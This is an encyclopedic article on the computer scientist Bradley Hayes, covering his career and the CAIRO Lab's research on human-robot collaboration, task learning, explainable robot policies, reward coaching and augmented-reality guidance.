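# Bradley Hayes: career, robotics research and public views on AI

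## Who is Bradley Hayes, and what path led to the CAIRO Lab?

Bradley Hayes is an American computer scientist who runs the Collaborative AI and Robotics Lab, known as CAIRO, at the University of Colorado Boulder. His field is human-robot collaboration, in which people and robots work on a shared task, usually in the same space. According to his university faculty page, his work aims to develop robots that can learn from people, work with them, and make them more efficient, more capable and safer.

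### The research problem

Robots have traditionally either run on their own, like robot vacuum cleaners and assembly-line arms, or been controlled by a human operator, like bomb-disposal and surgical robots. *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), a doctoral thesis by Matthew Luebbers that Hayes supervised, describes the weaknesses of both approaches. Autonomous robots struggle with messy, loosely defined jobs and can fail badly when they encounter something outside their programming or training. Remote control takes a lot of human labour, so it scales poorly. A third option is to make the robot a teammate, with the human and the robot each doing the part of the job they do better. But people are hard to predict, and the planning methods that coordinate several robots handle that much uncertainty poorly.

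In the abstract for a CU Boulder talk, *Explainable AI for Achieving Shared Expectations During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Hayes wrote that putting collaborative robots into places where people work was still "largely infeasible" because it is hard to ensure that they are both helpful and safe. The two requirements conflict because a robot that freezes whenever somebody comes near is safe but nearly useless, while one that keeps up its pace regardless will eventually hit someone.

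A large part of the solution is for robots and people to predict each other's behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Learning Through Robotics* (2019), an interview with the cybersecurity company Circadence, Hayes explained that a robot on a manufacturing task must infer a co-worker's goals from observation to do anything productive, avoid collisions and not be "infuriatingly" in the way. The person also needs to work out what the robot is doing. Hayes gave an example in a public question session on Reddit in November 2016, reproduced in his *Science AMA Series* (2023). A robot fetching a cup of coffee stops to take out the rubbish because the bin is full and it will soon have a coffee filter to throw away. Somebody watching who doesn't know the bin is full can easily think the robot is pursuing a purpose of its own.

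In this research, a *policy* is the rule that determines which action a robot takes in each situation. Engineers can write it by hand, or the robot can learn it. Researchers often write a policy as π, so π(*s*) is the action the robot takes in situation *s*. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action or outcome. For example, a robot might gain points for handing over the right screw and lose a large number for bumping into somebody. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The robot acts, receives rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total over the whole task, which may mean accepting a low score now for a higher one later.

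*Learning from demonstration* is a different way to get a policy. A person shows the robot examples of a skill, for instance by guiding its arm through the motion, rather than programming the skill directly. *Explainable AI* refers to methods that let a system explain its decisions in a way people can understand. Luebbers points out that a robot plans in states, actions and the optimisation of a reward function, whereas people make sense of plans through language, pictures and behaviour they can interpret. Teamwork therefore needs methods that translate between the two.

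### From Boston College to Yale

Hayes became interested in computer science as a child because he liked computer games and wanted to make some, he recalls in Boston College's *Alumnus Profile*. He did not initially plan to work on robots or do research. At Boston College, David Martin's data structures course had students write a program to play Connect Four using minimax, a method that picks the move with the best result against an opponent who always replies well. The students soon found that their programs played better than they did. Martin later supervised Hayes's senior thesis, for which Hayes built a large multi-touch screen in 2007–08 because he was interested in computer vision. Hayes now considers the project more engineering than research, and says he regrets not doing research as an undergraduate.

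Hayes spent his summers on industry internships, working on problems in which he had no background. He got the first, at IBM, after misreading an advertisement meant for students about to enter their final year, applying and passing the interview. He worked on internal tools and did a lot of parsing of XML, a format for structured data. In December 2005 he applied to Extreme Blue, an IBM programme in which small teams turn ideas into products, and was rejected within 48 hours. Months later IBM called to ask whether he was still interested, and accepted him after several interviews in a few days. His team built tools that helped large customers automate their checks for regulatory compliance. In his last internship, with an anti-malware team at Microsoft, Hayes designed a scripting language and its interpreter so that security experts could quickly write and test detectors that respond to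 a program's behaviour.

By Hayes's final year at Boston College, his earlier plan to launch a startup had faded. He wanted practical experience combining computer vision with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The MIT Media Lab's work in this area interested him, but he was keener on building things than on research, so he joined BAE Systems, a defence contractor with an office near Boston, and stayed for about a year and a half. People there encouraged him to return to university for a doctorate because he was interested in machine learning.

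Hayes earned his doctorate at Yale under the roboticist Brian Scassellati. He told the Reddit audience that joining a robotics lab had been "somewhat happenstance." He was drawn to artificial intelligence and machine learning, and at first saw robots as merely an interesting place to apply them. With Scassellati's help, he found that he enjoyed building whole systems and solving the problems peculiar to human-robot collaboration. He learned from this not to be too afraid of small diversions from what looks like the best path. This is his own account, given in hindsight, and the alumnus profile, also in his own words, agrees with it on the main points.

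The best available source for exact months is a secondary one, The Org's *Brad Hayes*, a profile on a website that publishes company organisation charts. It dates the Yale doctorate from September 2009 to October 2015 and gives the thesis subject as supportive behaviours for human-robot teaming. These are actions a robot takes to make a person's task easier without doing the task itself, such as holding a part steady while the person fastens it.

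### MIT and Boulder

In October 2015, according to the same profile, Hayes became a postdoctoral associate in MIT's Interactive Robotics Group, where he worked with Julie Shah until August 2017. During these years he also made DeepDrumpf, a Twitter bot that imitated Donald Trump and brought him a much wider audience than robotics had. The profile's dates for Yale and MIT run from September 2009 to August 2017, a month short of eight years. This roughly matches CU Boulder's account, which says he did eight years of research at the two universities before joining its faculty.

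Hayes's start at Boulder is better documented. Bobby Braun, then dean of engineering, announced the year's recruits at the end of August 2017 in CU Boulder's *CU Engineering Adds 35+ New Faculty Members* (2017), which lists Hayes as an assistant professor of computer science starting that autumn. He and three co-authors of a later robotics textbook all settled in the same department, which helps explain how closely the lab works with neighbouring labs.

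Hayes began teaching at CU Boulder in spring 2018 with a current-topics class, then taught Introduction to Robotics every autumn from 2018 to 2021, according to *Hayes, Bradley Hamilton*, the university's record of his courses. Students in that course work towards a complete navigation system that lets a miniature mobile robot sense where it is, plan a route and drive it. From 2020 he also taught Advanced Robotics, in which students work on a single "grand challenge" problem and the difficulties that come with it, such as building a map while working out the robot's position on it, or acting when the robot can observe only part of its surroundings.

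Hayes was later promoted to associate professor. An earlier version of his CU Boulder faculty page, *Bradley Hayes*, lists him at that rank and on sabbatical for the 2024–25 academic year. By July 2026 he was also the department's co-associate chair for undergraduate education.

### The CAIRO Lab

Audrow Nash (2019) introduced the CAIRO Lab in *Using Natural Language in Human-Robot Collaboration with Brad Hayes*, an episode of the Robohub podcast, as covering physical robots, software systems and decision-support tools. Its work aims to help people and machines achieve more together than either could alone. The lab lists manufacturing, disaster response, autonomous vehicles and space exploration as possible applications.

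The publication index CSAuthors gives some idea of how Hayes's subjects have shifted. Its entry *Bradley Hayes* lists at least 63 items from 2013 to 2025, though that count includes preprints, workshop reports and an editorial introduction as well as research papers. The titles from his Yale years cover topics such as how people perceive a robot's gaze and how a robot can discover a task's constraints. After moving to Boulder, he published papers on robots that learn skills under constraints a person can state, then on augmented reality (graphics that a headset overlays on the real scene), and then on a robotic cane for people who cannot rely on sight. His most recent subjects include generative models that fill in the unseen parts of a robot's map.

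Two of the lab's doctoral students, Aaquib Tabrez and Luebbers, finished in 2024 with theses on closely related questions. Tabrez defended on 17 July, according to Tabrez (2024), in *Thesis Defense*, and the next month began a postdoctoral post with Stefanos Nikolaidis at the University of Southern California. Tabrez's thesis is about managing trust and influence between people and robots through explanations and several channels of communication. Its stated goal is "mental model alignment", a phrase that also appears in the title of Luebbers's thesis. Luebbers defines a mental model as any abstract representation of reality that a person or robot uses to reason and decide. Aligning two of them means that each side has a correct picture of the task and of what the other is about to do, which is very nearly what Hayes means by shared expectations.

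In his thesis acknowledgements, Luebbers thanks Hayes for six years of advising, so they began working together in about 2018, early in the lab's life. He also names Tabrez, Connor Brooks, Carl Mueller, Yi-Shiuan Tung, Christine Chang and Kyler Ruvane as co-authors who worked with him in the lab on parts of the thesis. Chang and Emily Jensen also earned their doctorates in the lab.

Students link Hayes's lab to other Boulder robotics groups as much as professors do. Alessandro Roncone, who leads the Human Interaction and Robotics (HIRO) Group, sat on both the Tabrez and the Luebbers committees, as did the roboticist Daniel Szafir. Roncone and Hayes jointly advise Tung, who had earlier worked with Shah at MIT on flexible assembly lines. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), by Tung, Luebbers, Roncone and Hayes, came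 out of that joint supervision. Tung presented it at the Human-Robot Interaction conference in Boulder in March 2024, according to *Yi-Shiuan Tung*. Hayes shares another doctoral student, Lorin Achey, with Christoffer Heckman, whose Autonomous Robotics and Perception Group works on how mobile robots sense and map unknown places. Achey studies perception for autonomous vehicles, with an emphasis on explainable and safe systems, according to *About*. Hayes has also co-directed the university's interdisciplinary research theme in autonomous systems.

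### Textbook, company post and honours

Roncone and Heckman also co-wrote the textbook *Introduction to Autonomous Robots* with Hayes and Nikolaus Correll, whose Boulder lab works on robotic manipulation and on materials with built-in sensing and computation. *Authors*, on the book's website, describes their research, which ranges from navigation in difficult environments to swarms of robots and includes Hayes's algorithms for robots that work with people. The book is for upper-level undergraduates, according to Penguin's listing, *Bradley Hayes*, and has additional resources online.

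Outside the university, Hayes became chief technology officer of Circadence in October 2018. The company trains cybersecurity staff through game-like exercises in simulated networks. The university announced the appointment on 18 October under the headline *Computer science faculty member named CTO of Boulder cybersecurity firm* (2018). In an interview with Circadence three months later, Hayes connected the job to robotics. A robot teammate has to infer a co-worker's intentions from their actions, and a program defending a network could likewise infer the intentions of the people on it, so that defenders can act before an intruder succeeds. Automated agents can also play the attacker in training, which is cheaper than hiring skilled people to do it.

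Hayes is probably still Circadence's technology chief, but there is little reliable evidence from after about 2023. A speaker biography from around that year, Talking Robotics' *Bradley Hayes*, lists him in the role, building large simulations for testing systems that join computers to physical machinery. Circadence's *About Us* page still listed him in late November 2026, but it had Latin filler text in place of the executives' biographies, so it may be a neglected draft. The Org gives no end date for the job, but it also still lists Hayes as an assistant professor, which has been out of date since at least the sabbatical year.

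According to his Talking Robotics biography, Hayes has received "nominations and awards" from the University of Colorado Boulder and from the research communities around three conferences, Human-Robot Interaction, AAMAS (on autonomous agents) and RO-MAN (on robots and human communication). The biography gives no years or papers and doesn't separate awards from nominations, so it can't be used to compile a list of his awards.

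## What did the research at Yale and MIT contribute?

At Yale, Hayes and Scassellati worked on supportive behaviours because a robot that only assists needs far less skill than one that assembles a bookcase by itself. Weir (2015), in *Can robots make good teammates?*, reported Hayes's view that such robots could help in small workshops and in the homes of people who have lost some independence, without "waiting 20 years" for robots that do whole jobs alone.

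A robot helper has to know how the parts of a task fit together and choose help that is worth giving. Hayes and Scassellati wrote a paper on each problem.

### Learning the structure of a task

A hierarchical task network is an outline of a job. "Build the chair" is at the top, stages such as "fit the supports" are below it, and single motions that a robot can perform or recognise are at the bottom. In *Social Hierarchical Learning*, a summary of his doctoral research, Hayes (2015) explained that he wanted such outlines because the existing methods for guessing a person's goal or planning a team's actions were good but relied on somebody supplying a detailed model of the task. The techniques for building those models needed information that is very hard to extract when the robot has only watched people work.

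Hayes and Scassellati (2016), in *Autonomously Constructing Hierarchical Task Networks for Planning and Human-Robot Collaboration*, presented an algorithm that works out a task's outline from the order of its steps, with very little information about what the steps mean. It looks for chains, which are steps that always follow one another in the same order, and cliques, which are groups of steps that people do in any order.

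For example, a chair might have a left support, a right support, a seat and a back. One person attaches them in that order, and another does the same but attaches the right support first. Each step is drawn as a dot, with an arrow to each step that came directly after it. Arrows run both ways between the two supports, so their order doesn't matter and they form a clique. The back always follows the seat, so those two form a chain. The algorithm collapses each group into a single dot and repeats the search. "Supports" followed by "seat and back" is another chain, so it collapses that too. The one remaining dot represents the whole chair, and the record of what went into each dot is the outline.

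The outline lets a robot guess what its partner is doing at several levels of detail. Someone who reaches for the right support is attaching that support, partway through the supports stage, and building a chair. Hayes made these guesses with hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer the current stage of the task, which the robot can't see directly, from what it can observe. He called this a proof of concept and reported that it improved the robot's estimate of where the task stood while keeping the computational savings of a hierarchy. A robot that has learned "fit the supports" as a unit may also be able to reuse it on a table.

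*Learning Hierarchical Task Networks with Preferences from Unannotated Demonstrations*, a 2020 conference paper by Chen, Shrivatsav and colleagues, tested the Hayes and Scassellati method against the group's own algorithm and an older one based on grammars. In one comparison, the algorithms learned to make salads from recordings of people in a kitchen. Whenever the Hayes and Scassellati method managed to produce a task network, every plan from it ended in a valid salad, meaning one with lettuce, tomato, cheese and a proper dressing. The grammar-based method produced a valid salad 88 to 92% of the time. The Hayes and Scassellati networks also gave shorter plans than the people had followed, which helps a robot do the job efficiently but makes the networks less useful for predicting what a person will do.

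But the method often failed to produce a network at all, and it failed more often as the number of demonstrations grew. People's habits rarely fall into neat cliques and chains, and each new recording adds arrows that can break the pattern. Identifying a clique also takes a lot of evidence. Four chair legs can go on in 24 different orders, and a handful of demonstrations will show only a few of them.

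Even when it succeeds, the method can lose information. Chen and colleagues gave it three demonstrations of someone preparing two drinks, where ice has to go into a glass before the drink does. In two of them, the person put ice in both glasses and then poured both drinks. In the third, the person finished the first glass before starting the second. The learned network allowed only the approach of putting ice in both glasses first. A robot relying on it would offer more ice while its partner reached for the bottle. Chen and colleagues had an interest in making their own algorithm look good, but the drinks example is simple enough to check by hand, and their objection seems to apply to methods of this kind generally.

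Hayes had already worked on part of the remedy in earlier research with Scassellati, in which the robot steered its instructor towards more informative examples instead of waiting for a missing order of steps to turn up by chance. *How to be Helpful?* (2017), a follow-up from Yale, used a richer kind of outline that the same researchers had introduced in an earlier paper. This outline adds an "either/or" operator to the ones for ordered and unordered steps, so a single outline can include two different ways of doing a stage. The follow-up also showed that a robot can assist with a step without knowing how to do it, as long as it knows which objects the step uses and whether holding the part steady would be useful.

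### Choosing how to help

Hayes sorted supportive behaviours into five kinds: steadying materials, fetching them, handling an object jointly with the person, alerting the person to something, and guiding the person to the next stage. In all five, the person leads and the robot assists. The hard part is choosing what to do and when, because a robot that fetches the wrong part at the wrong moment clutters the bench without helping.

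Hayes and Scassellati (2015), in *Effective robot teammate behaviors for supporting sequential manipulation tasks*, treated the choice as an optimisation problem. The robot has a model of the task and a model of how its partner is likely to go about it. It imagines giving some form of help, works out how the partner's job would go afterwards, and compares the result with other forms of help. In simplified form, it looks for the support plan *h* that makes this sum as small as possible:

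Σ *w*(*T*) × *d*(*T*, *h*)

Here *T* stands for each way the partner might do the job, *w*(*T*) is the weight the robot gives it, and *d*(*T*, *h*) is how long it would take with help *h*.

Suppose a person building the chair has a 0.7 probability of starting with the supports and a 0.3 probability of starting with the seat. If the robot holds the supports steady, the job takes 6 minutes when the person starts with the supports and 10 when they start with the seat, an average of 7.2. If it fetches the seat instead, the times are 9 and 5 minutes, an average of 7.8, so the robot should hold the supports. If the two starting points were equally likely, the averages would be 8 and 7, and it should fetch the seat. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the robot's best action depends on what its partner is likely to do, so it needs a model of the partner as well as the chair.

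The planner combines symbolic planning, which deals with which steps must come before others, and geometric planning, which deals with where things are, what an arm can reach and what is in the way. It needs both because a robot can reduce either the mental or the physical effort of a task. Laying out the next three parts in order means the person doesn't have to remember the sequence, and moving a heavy part closer means they don't have to stretch for it. Hayes and Scassellati called the approach "agent-decoupled". The robot plans its help around the partner's work instead of making a joint plan for both of them, which suits people because they tend not to follow plans that a robot has made for them.

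They evaluated the algorithm on complex circuit-building problems and presented it as a way to generate behaviours that reduce a teammate's mental and physical burdens. They don't quantify the reduction in their abstract, so it is better evidence that a robot can work out sensible ways to help than that the help saves people much time.

Speed is a serious problem for this approach. Hayes told Weir that a robot might simulate "hundreds of thousands of different possibilities" before guessing what would be helpful, which can take a long time, and that for some tasks it may never find an answer. Alternatively, a person can show the robot what to do. In the doctoral work, the robot attached each demonstrated behaviour to a particular stage of the task, so that "steady the frame", for example, belonged to "attach left support". When the robot judged that the person had reached that stage, it could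 offer the matching help. It could also consider whether the same behaviour would be useful elsewhere. This method connects the two lines of Yale research, because the robot must know the stages of a task before it can attach help to them.

### Advice on a labour ward

At MIT, Hayes joined a team studying whether nurses and doctors on a labour and delivery floor would trust a robot's scheduling advice too much. The team's 2016 paper, *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, has ten authors, with Matthew Gombolay first, Yang second, Hayes third and Julie Shah last, so Hayes shouldn't get the main credit for it.

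According to Robohub's *MIT robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*, the software learned from human schedulers by comparing each action they took with all the actions they could have taken at that moment but didn't. Nobody had to rank the options by hand. Nurses and doctors accepted its good recommendations 90% of the time, and they misjudged when to rely on its advice about as often when it came from a robot as when it came from a computer. The team also piloted a robot that assisted the nurses who coordinate the labor floor.

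### Asking a robot about its policy

People can judge advice, or a robot's next move, much better if they know the reasons behind it. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that lets co-workers ask a robot for those reasons. Reading the robot's code often doesn't reveal them. A control program may have thousands of lines, only a few of which matter to the person standing next to the machine, and a neural network's policy is a mass of numbers that a reader can't interpret. The system therefore builds a separate model of how the robot behaves and answers from that instead of trying to interpret the code.

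A programmer first marks the functions in the control code that make the robot do something, such as inspect a part, and the variables that describe the situation, such as whether the camera has detected anything. As the robot runs, the system records each action and the state of the world at the time. From these records it builds a model of which states the robot encountered, what it did in each, and what happened next. Because the model depends only on recorded behaviour, the method works whether the robot is controlled by if-then rules or a neural network. However, the model doesn't cover situations that never came up, so the system can't describe what the robot would do in an emergency if it has never encountered one.

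A co-worker can ask three kinds of question: when the robot takes some action, what it does in some situation, or why it didn't do something. The system matches the question's wording to a template with a blank. "When do you inspect the part?" fits the "when" template, with "inspect the part" in the blank. The system searches its model for the states in which the robot inspects parts.

That search might return hundreds of states, each a string of sensor readings, which is no use as an answer. The system therefore describes the states using *communicable predicates*, which are true-or-false tests on the state of the world, each paired with a phrase that puts the result into words. For example, a predicate might check a camera variable and be paired with the phrase "a part is in view". Applying a set of predicates to a state turns the readings into a row of true and false values. The system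 then looks for a logical formula that is true in the states where the robot inspects and false in the others.

The first formula it gets this way is usually long and repetitive, so it needs shortening. Hayes and Shah give a small example with two predicates, C1 and C2. Suppose the robot takes an action in states where "C1 and not C2" is true, and also in states where "not C1 and not C2" is true. Whether C1 holds makes no difference, since the robot acts either way:

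(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)
= (C1 or not C1) and not C2
= not C2

If C1 stands for "the belt is moving" and C2 for "a part is in view", the raw answer would be that the robot waits when C1 is true and C2 is false, or when both are false. This simplifies to waiting when C2 is false. The system then replaces each remaining predicate with its phrase, which gives the final sentence, "The robot waits when no part is in view."

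"Why didn't you?" questions take an extra step because answering them requires a comparison. In Hayes and Shah's example, a co-worker asks a robot beside a conveyor belt why it didn't inspect a part. The system describes the robot's current state and the states in which it does inspect, then looks for the predicates that differ. Suppose the robot inspects when the feed is on and a part is in view, and at that moment the feed was on but the camera had detected nothing. The answer would be that it didn't inspect because no part was in view. A co-worker who could see a part there would then know to check the camera rather than the arm, even without having read the robot's code.

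But this explanation is limited because it gives the conditions under which the robot acts and leaves out the purpose. With this method, the coffee-fetching robot from Hayes's Reddit session could explain that it takes out the rubbish when the bin is full, but not that it does so to make room for the coffee filter, which is the reason for the detour.

### Three tests, and the limits they exposed

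Hayes and Shah tried the system on three controllers of very different types.

| Task | Type of controller | Predicates | Possible true/false combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on a 4-by-4 grid | Reinforcement learning with a table of values | 9 | 512 |
| Balancing a pole | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 10 | 1,024 |
| Inspecting parts | Rules written by hand | 6 | 64 |

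In the delivery task, the robot's policy came from a table that stores a value for each action in each state. The system built its model from 250 recorded actions. The task used a grid of 16 squares, which is smaller than most workplaces, so there were about 16 actions per square and the recordings could cover most of the possible situations.

The pole-balancing task is a harder test. A cart has to move left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and the network chooses the direction from continuous quantities such as the pole's angle and how fast it is falling. The system's summary of this policy was only approximately right, as one would expect. The network can change its decision at any point along a continuous range, but ten true-or-false predicates can only divide that range into blocks. If the network's decision changes partway through a block, the summary will be wrong about some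 of the states inside it. More predicates would make the blocks smaller and the summary more accurate, but also longer and harder for a person to follow.

More predicates also require more computing time. Each one doubles the number of possible combinations, so the exact method of finding the shortest formula takes exponentially longer. Ten predicates give about a thousand combinations, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. Engineers who design computer chips face the same problem, and often use faster methods that find a short formula but don't guarantee it is the shortest. A robot could do the same, since a co-worker will hardly mind an extra clause in its answer.

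The system's dependence on people seems more concerning. Somebody has to write every predicate and question template, and an explanation can only mention what the predicates cover. If the inspection robot stops whenever its motor overheats and nobody has written a predicate about temperature, the system can't give a correct answer. It may give a wrong one if overheating happened to coincide in the records with something it can describe. An engineer could catch such a mistake most easily in the inspection robot, by comparing the answer with its hand-written rules. People need explanations most for neural networks, which have no readable rules to check an answer against.

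Hayes and Shah say their system helps non-experts diagnose faults, but they report no user study. Their three cases show that one method can produce readable descriptions of very different controllers. They don't show whether a factory worker given such a description would find the fault faster or trust the robot more sensibly. Testing that requires experiments with people, which Hayes's lab in Boulder later took up.

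## What has the CAIRO Lab found about robots that explain and guide?

Much of the CAIRO Lab's research tests whether people and robots work better together when each can correct the other's understanding of the task. Hayes and Shah's 2017 system let a person question a robot about its policy. In Boulder, Hayes and his students also had robots look for gaps in the person's understanding, and ran experiments to see whether pointing out those gaps helped.

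### Coaching people on the reward function

In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes assumed that a person who makes a bad move is planning sensibly but doesn't know part of the reward function. In their example, a grid has 10 points in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. Someone who heads left probably doesn't know about the 100 points, so the robot should mention them.

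The robot treats the reward function as a list of components, each of which the person may or may not know. It trains a policy for every combination of known and unknown components and checks how well each policy predicts the person's moves. If *L*ᵢ is the probability of the observed moves under combination *i*, that combination's score is

exp(*L*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*L*ⱼ)

If there are two combinations, and the moves have a probability of 0.6 under one and 0.1 under the other, the scores are about 0.62 and 0.38. Dividing each probability by their sum would give 0.86 and 0.14, so with this formula one stretch of play shifts the robot's estimate only modestly.

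Next, the robot simulates the rest of the task as the person would probably play it and adds up the true rewards. It repeats the simulation, filling in one missing component at a time, and picks the component that raises the total most. It then tells the person that their move will lead to failure, and why. Talking doesn't advance the task, so the robot also weighs whether to interrupt.

The researchers tested this with 26 people, who each played a colour version of sudoku with a robot arm. No row of the 6-by-6 board could repeat a colour, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. The person and the robot each filled the three rows nearest them, so early choices on one side could make the middle of the board impossible to finish. Before placing a block, the person had to set it down and solve a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt. One group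 heard only that the move would make the game fail, while the other also heard which rule the move would end up breaking.

Eight of ten games ended early when the robot gave no reason, compared with two of ten when it did. Many people ignored the warnings that came without a reason. One participant reported not believing the robot because it "did not give details regarding the wrong step". If reasons made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small study, although the researchers hadn't expected the difference and the participants were all young people with science or engineering backgrounds.

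The experiment supports giving reasons more strongly than it supports the method of working out what a person believes. The game had only three reward components (the two rules and winning), so there were only eight possible combinations. The robot knew every solution in advance and could have caught a fatal move just by checking the board.

### Choosing what to say in larger problems

Like the 2017 method, reward coaching quickly becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) addresses larger problems, in which a robot may have many facts to correct and little time. *Policy elicitation* means getting someone to change their policy by telling them about the rewards. In a burning building, for example, listing every dangerous spot would take too long, but "the centre hallway is on fire"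 might be enough to send a person the right way.

Their method chooses the words with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each available phrase *j* has a variable *x*ⱼ, which is 1 if the robot uses the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises

Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *L* Σₖ Σⱼ *v*ₖⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is the cost of phrase *j*, such as its length. The value *v*ₖⱼ is 1 if phrase *j* would also warn the person away from place *k* on the route they should take, and *L* is a large penalty for such a warning. Together, the chosen phrases must cover every danger the person would otherwise run into.

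Suppose the fire is in the centre hallway and the safe way out is by the north stairs. "The north half is on fire" has a cost of 2 and covers the hallway, but it also covers the stairs. If *L* is 1,000, its total is at least 1,002. "The centre hallway is on fire" costs 3 and leaves the stairs open, so the program picks it. (These numbers are invented.)

The program could choose among nearly 10,000 phrases in under 50 seconds, whereas the 2017 method needed one to two minutes for ten. The comparison is not exact, because the newer method works out in advance where each phrase is true and allows approximate descriptions, while the older method requires exact ones. The newer method's running time grows in proportion to the number of phrases, but that number can grow very rapidly if the robot can combine phrases freely.

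Approximation also means that the robot may say things that are partly false, such as calling a hallway "burning" when some of it is clear. The person takes the right route but is left with a wrong picture of the building, which conflicts with the lab's goal of having people and robots share an accurate one. The approximation is probably worth the inaccuracy in an evacuation, but less so for two partners who have to keep making decisions together.

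Tabrez and colleagues tested the method on simulated evacuees, whose rewards rose substantially after the advice. They also demonstrated it with one robot stopping another from throwing away an energy drink. But simulated people believe what they are told, which the sudoku players often didn't. The journal version came out in September 2025, according to CSAuthors. Its title, *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, no longer includes the words "elicitation" and "manipulation".

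### Advice people follow and advice they trust

In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teaming* (2022), the lab compared two ways for a robot to guide someone continuously, using an augmented reality game like Minesweeper. Prescriptive guidance uses arrows and pins to show people where to go. Descriptive guidance shows a heatmap of where the targets are likely to be and leaves the decision to the person. Combining them improved people's performance, trust and independence.

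Each kind has a weakness when used alone. An arrow that suddenly changes direction looks like a mistake, and people tend to disregard it. A heatmap can be read in many ways, which makes people's behaviour harder for the robot to predict. In a 2023 follow-up, *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues studied when a robot should justify a change of advice and what it should say.

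For the timing, the robot calculates two mismatches. *D* is the difference between the reward it expects from its recommended route and the reward the person expects from theirs. *T* measures how far the two routes differ, and differences close to the person count for more. The value of a justification is

*V* = max(*αD*, *βT*, *γD* + *κT*)

The designer sets the four weights and a penalty for interrupting, and the robot speaks when *V* is greater than the penalty. The robot can't observe what the person expects, so it assumes they still believe the last advice they got. Ten graduate students watched recorded games and rated the usefulness of justifications timed this way at 4.16 out of 5. The same number of justifications given at regular intervals got 2.74, and justifications on every turn got 2.34.

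In the main experiment, 91 people played an online treasure hunt in which drones searched a maze and recommended where to dig. Some players saw justifications based on outcomes, such as how many moves the new path would take to reach a treasure compared with the old one. Others saw evidence about the maze, given as the old and new probabilities of finding treasure. A third group saw no justifications.

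| Average result | Outcomes | Evidence | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Players who saw outcomes followed the advice more and found more treasure than either of the other groups, but they trusted the system less than players who saw evidence. It is less clear that a justification changed players' decisions on the turn when it appeared. On those turns, players who saw outcomes followed the advice 55.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% on equivalent turns for players without justifications, and the difference was not statistically significant.

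The drones in this game gave good advice, so following it helped. Luebbers and colleagues warn that with worse drones, the persuasive justifications would probably have made people do worse. They recommend that robots justify their advice with outcomes when the robot is more competent than the person, and with evidence when the person is more competent. This is sensible, but they didn't vary the drones' competence, so the second half of the recommendation is largely untested. Their proposed headset interface would choose between the two kinds of justification according to the drone's confidence, so a drone that was confident but wrong would use the more persuasive kind.

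### Do explanations help other teams?

Research outside the lab also finds that the explanations people like don't always help them. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people built a house in Minecraft with a software teammate they hadn't worked with before. In a first study, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about the teammate. A short phrase about its current decision helped them understand what it was doing. A full decision tree, which showed how it chose its actions, also helped them predict what it would do next.

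Thirty people then played. The 13 slower builders finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the decision tree. The 17 faster builders took longer with explanations, probably because reading them was distracting. Players still rated the teammate with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the one that explained nothing. The researchers split the players into novices and experts only after seeing their building times, so the exact dividing line deserves some caution. Even so, this result and the treasure hunt together give good reason not to judge explanations by asking people whether they like them.

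Explanations without context can also make people overconfident. *Explanation styles for trustworthy autonomous systems* (2023) reports this result from an online study in which participants watched videos of robots doing an inspection. Telling participants what the robot had done earlier raised their trust and helped them keep an accurate picture of its behaviour, but only when the explanation also included context.

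In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted online in August 2026, Narayan (2025) tested teaching methods borrowed from the classroom. Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two simulated robots from demonstrations. Some also explained their predictions, and others corrected examples of wrong behaviour. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. When thirty of the participants returned about a day later, the two groups with extra exercises had improved slightly, while the control group had got worse. These differences were not statistically significant, so the abstract's suggestion that the exercises improve retention is too strong.

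Narayan's results are more useful as a check on reward coaching. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and they predicted the robots' behaviour better than most of the others. The assumption behind the sudoku coach therefore seems reasonable for most people. The other ten mostly copied earlier examples, restated the instructions or described how confused they were, so a coach that always looks for a missing reward could easily misread them.

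### When people ignore the robot

Ignoring a robot can lead to an injury when the robot is a flying drone, rather than just a lost game as in the sudoku study. *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality* (Chang, Luebbers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 20 students fetched toy blocks from bins around a room while a quadcopter flew between the same bins. Through a headset, the students saw the floor divided into coloured squares. Blue squares belonged to the person, red ones to the robot and yellow ones to nobody, and the students had been told to walk only on blue.

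Half of the 20 students shared the floor with the drone, and the other half took turns with it. Partway through, the researchers deliberately made the blue path back disappear for 60 seconds after the student had reached a bin. Five students walked back across the forbidden squares, two from the shared-floor group and three from the turn-taking group. Some assumed there was a glitch, and one was sure of being faster than the drone. With so few participants, the true rate in a similar population could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, and even 11% would be a serious problem in a warehouse.

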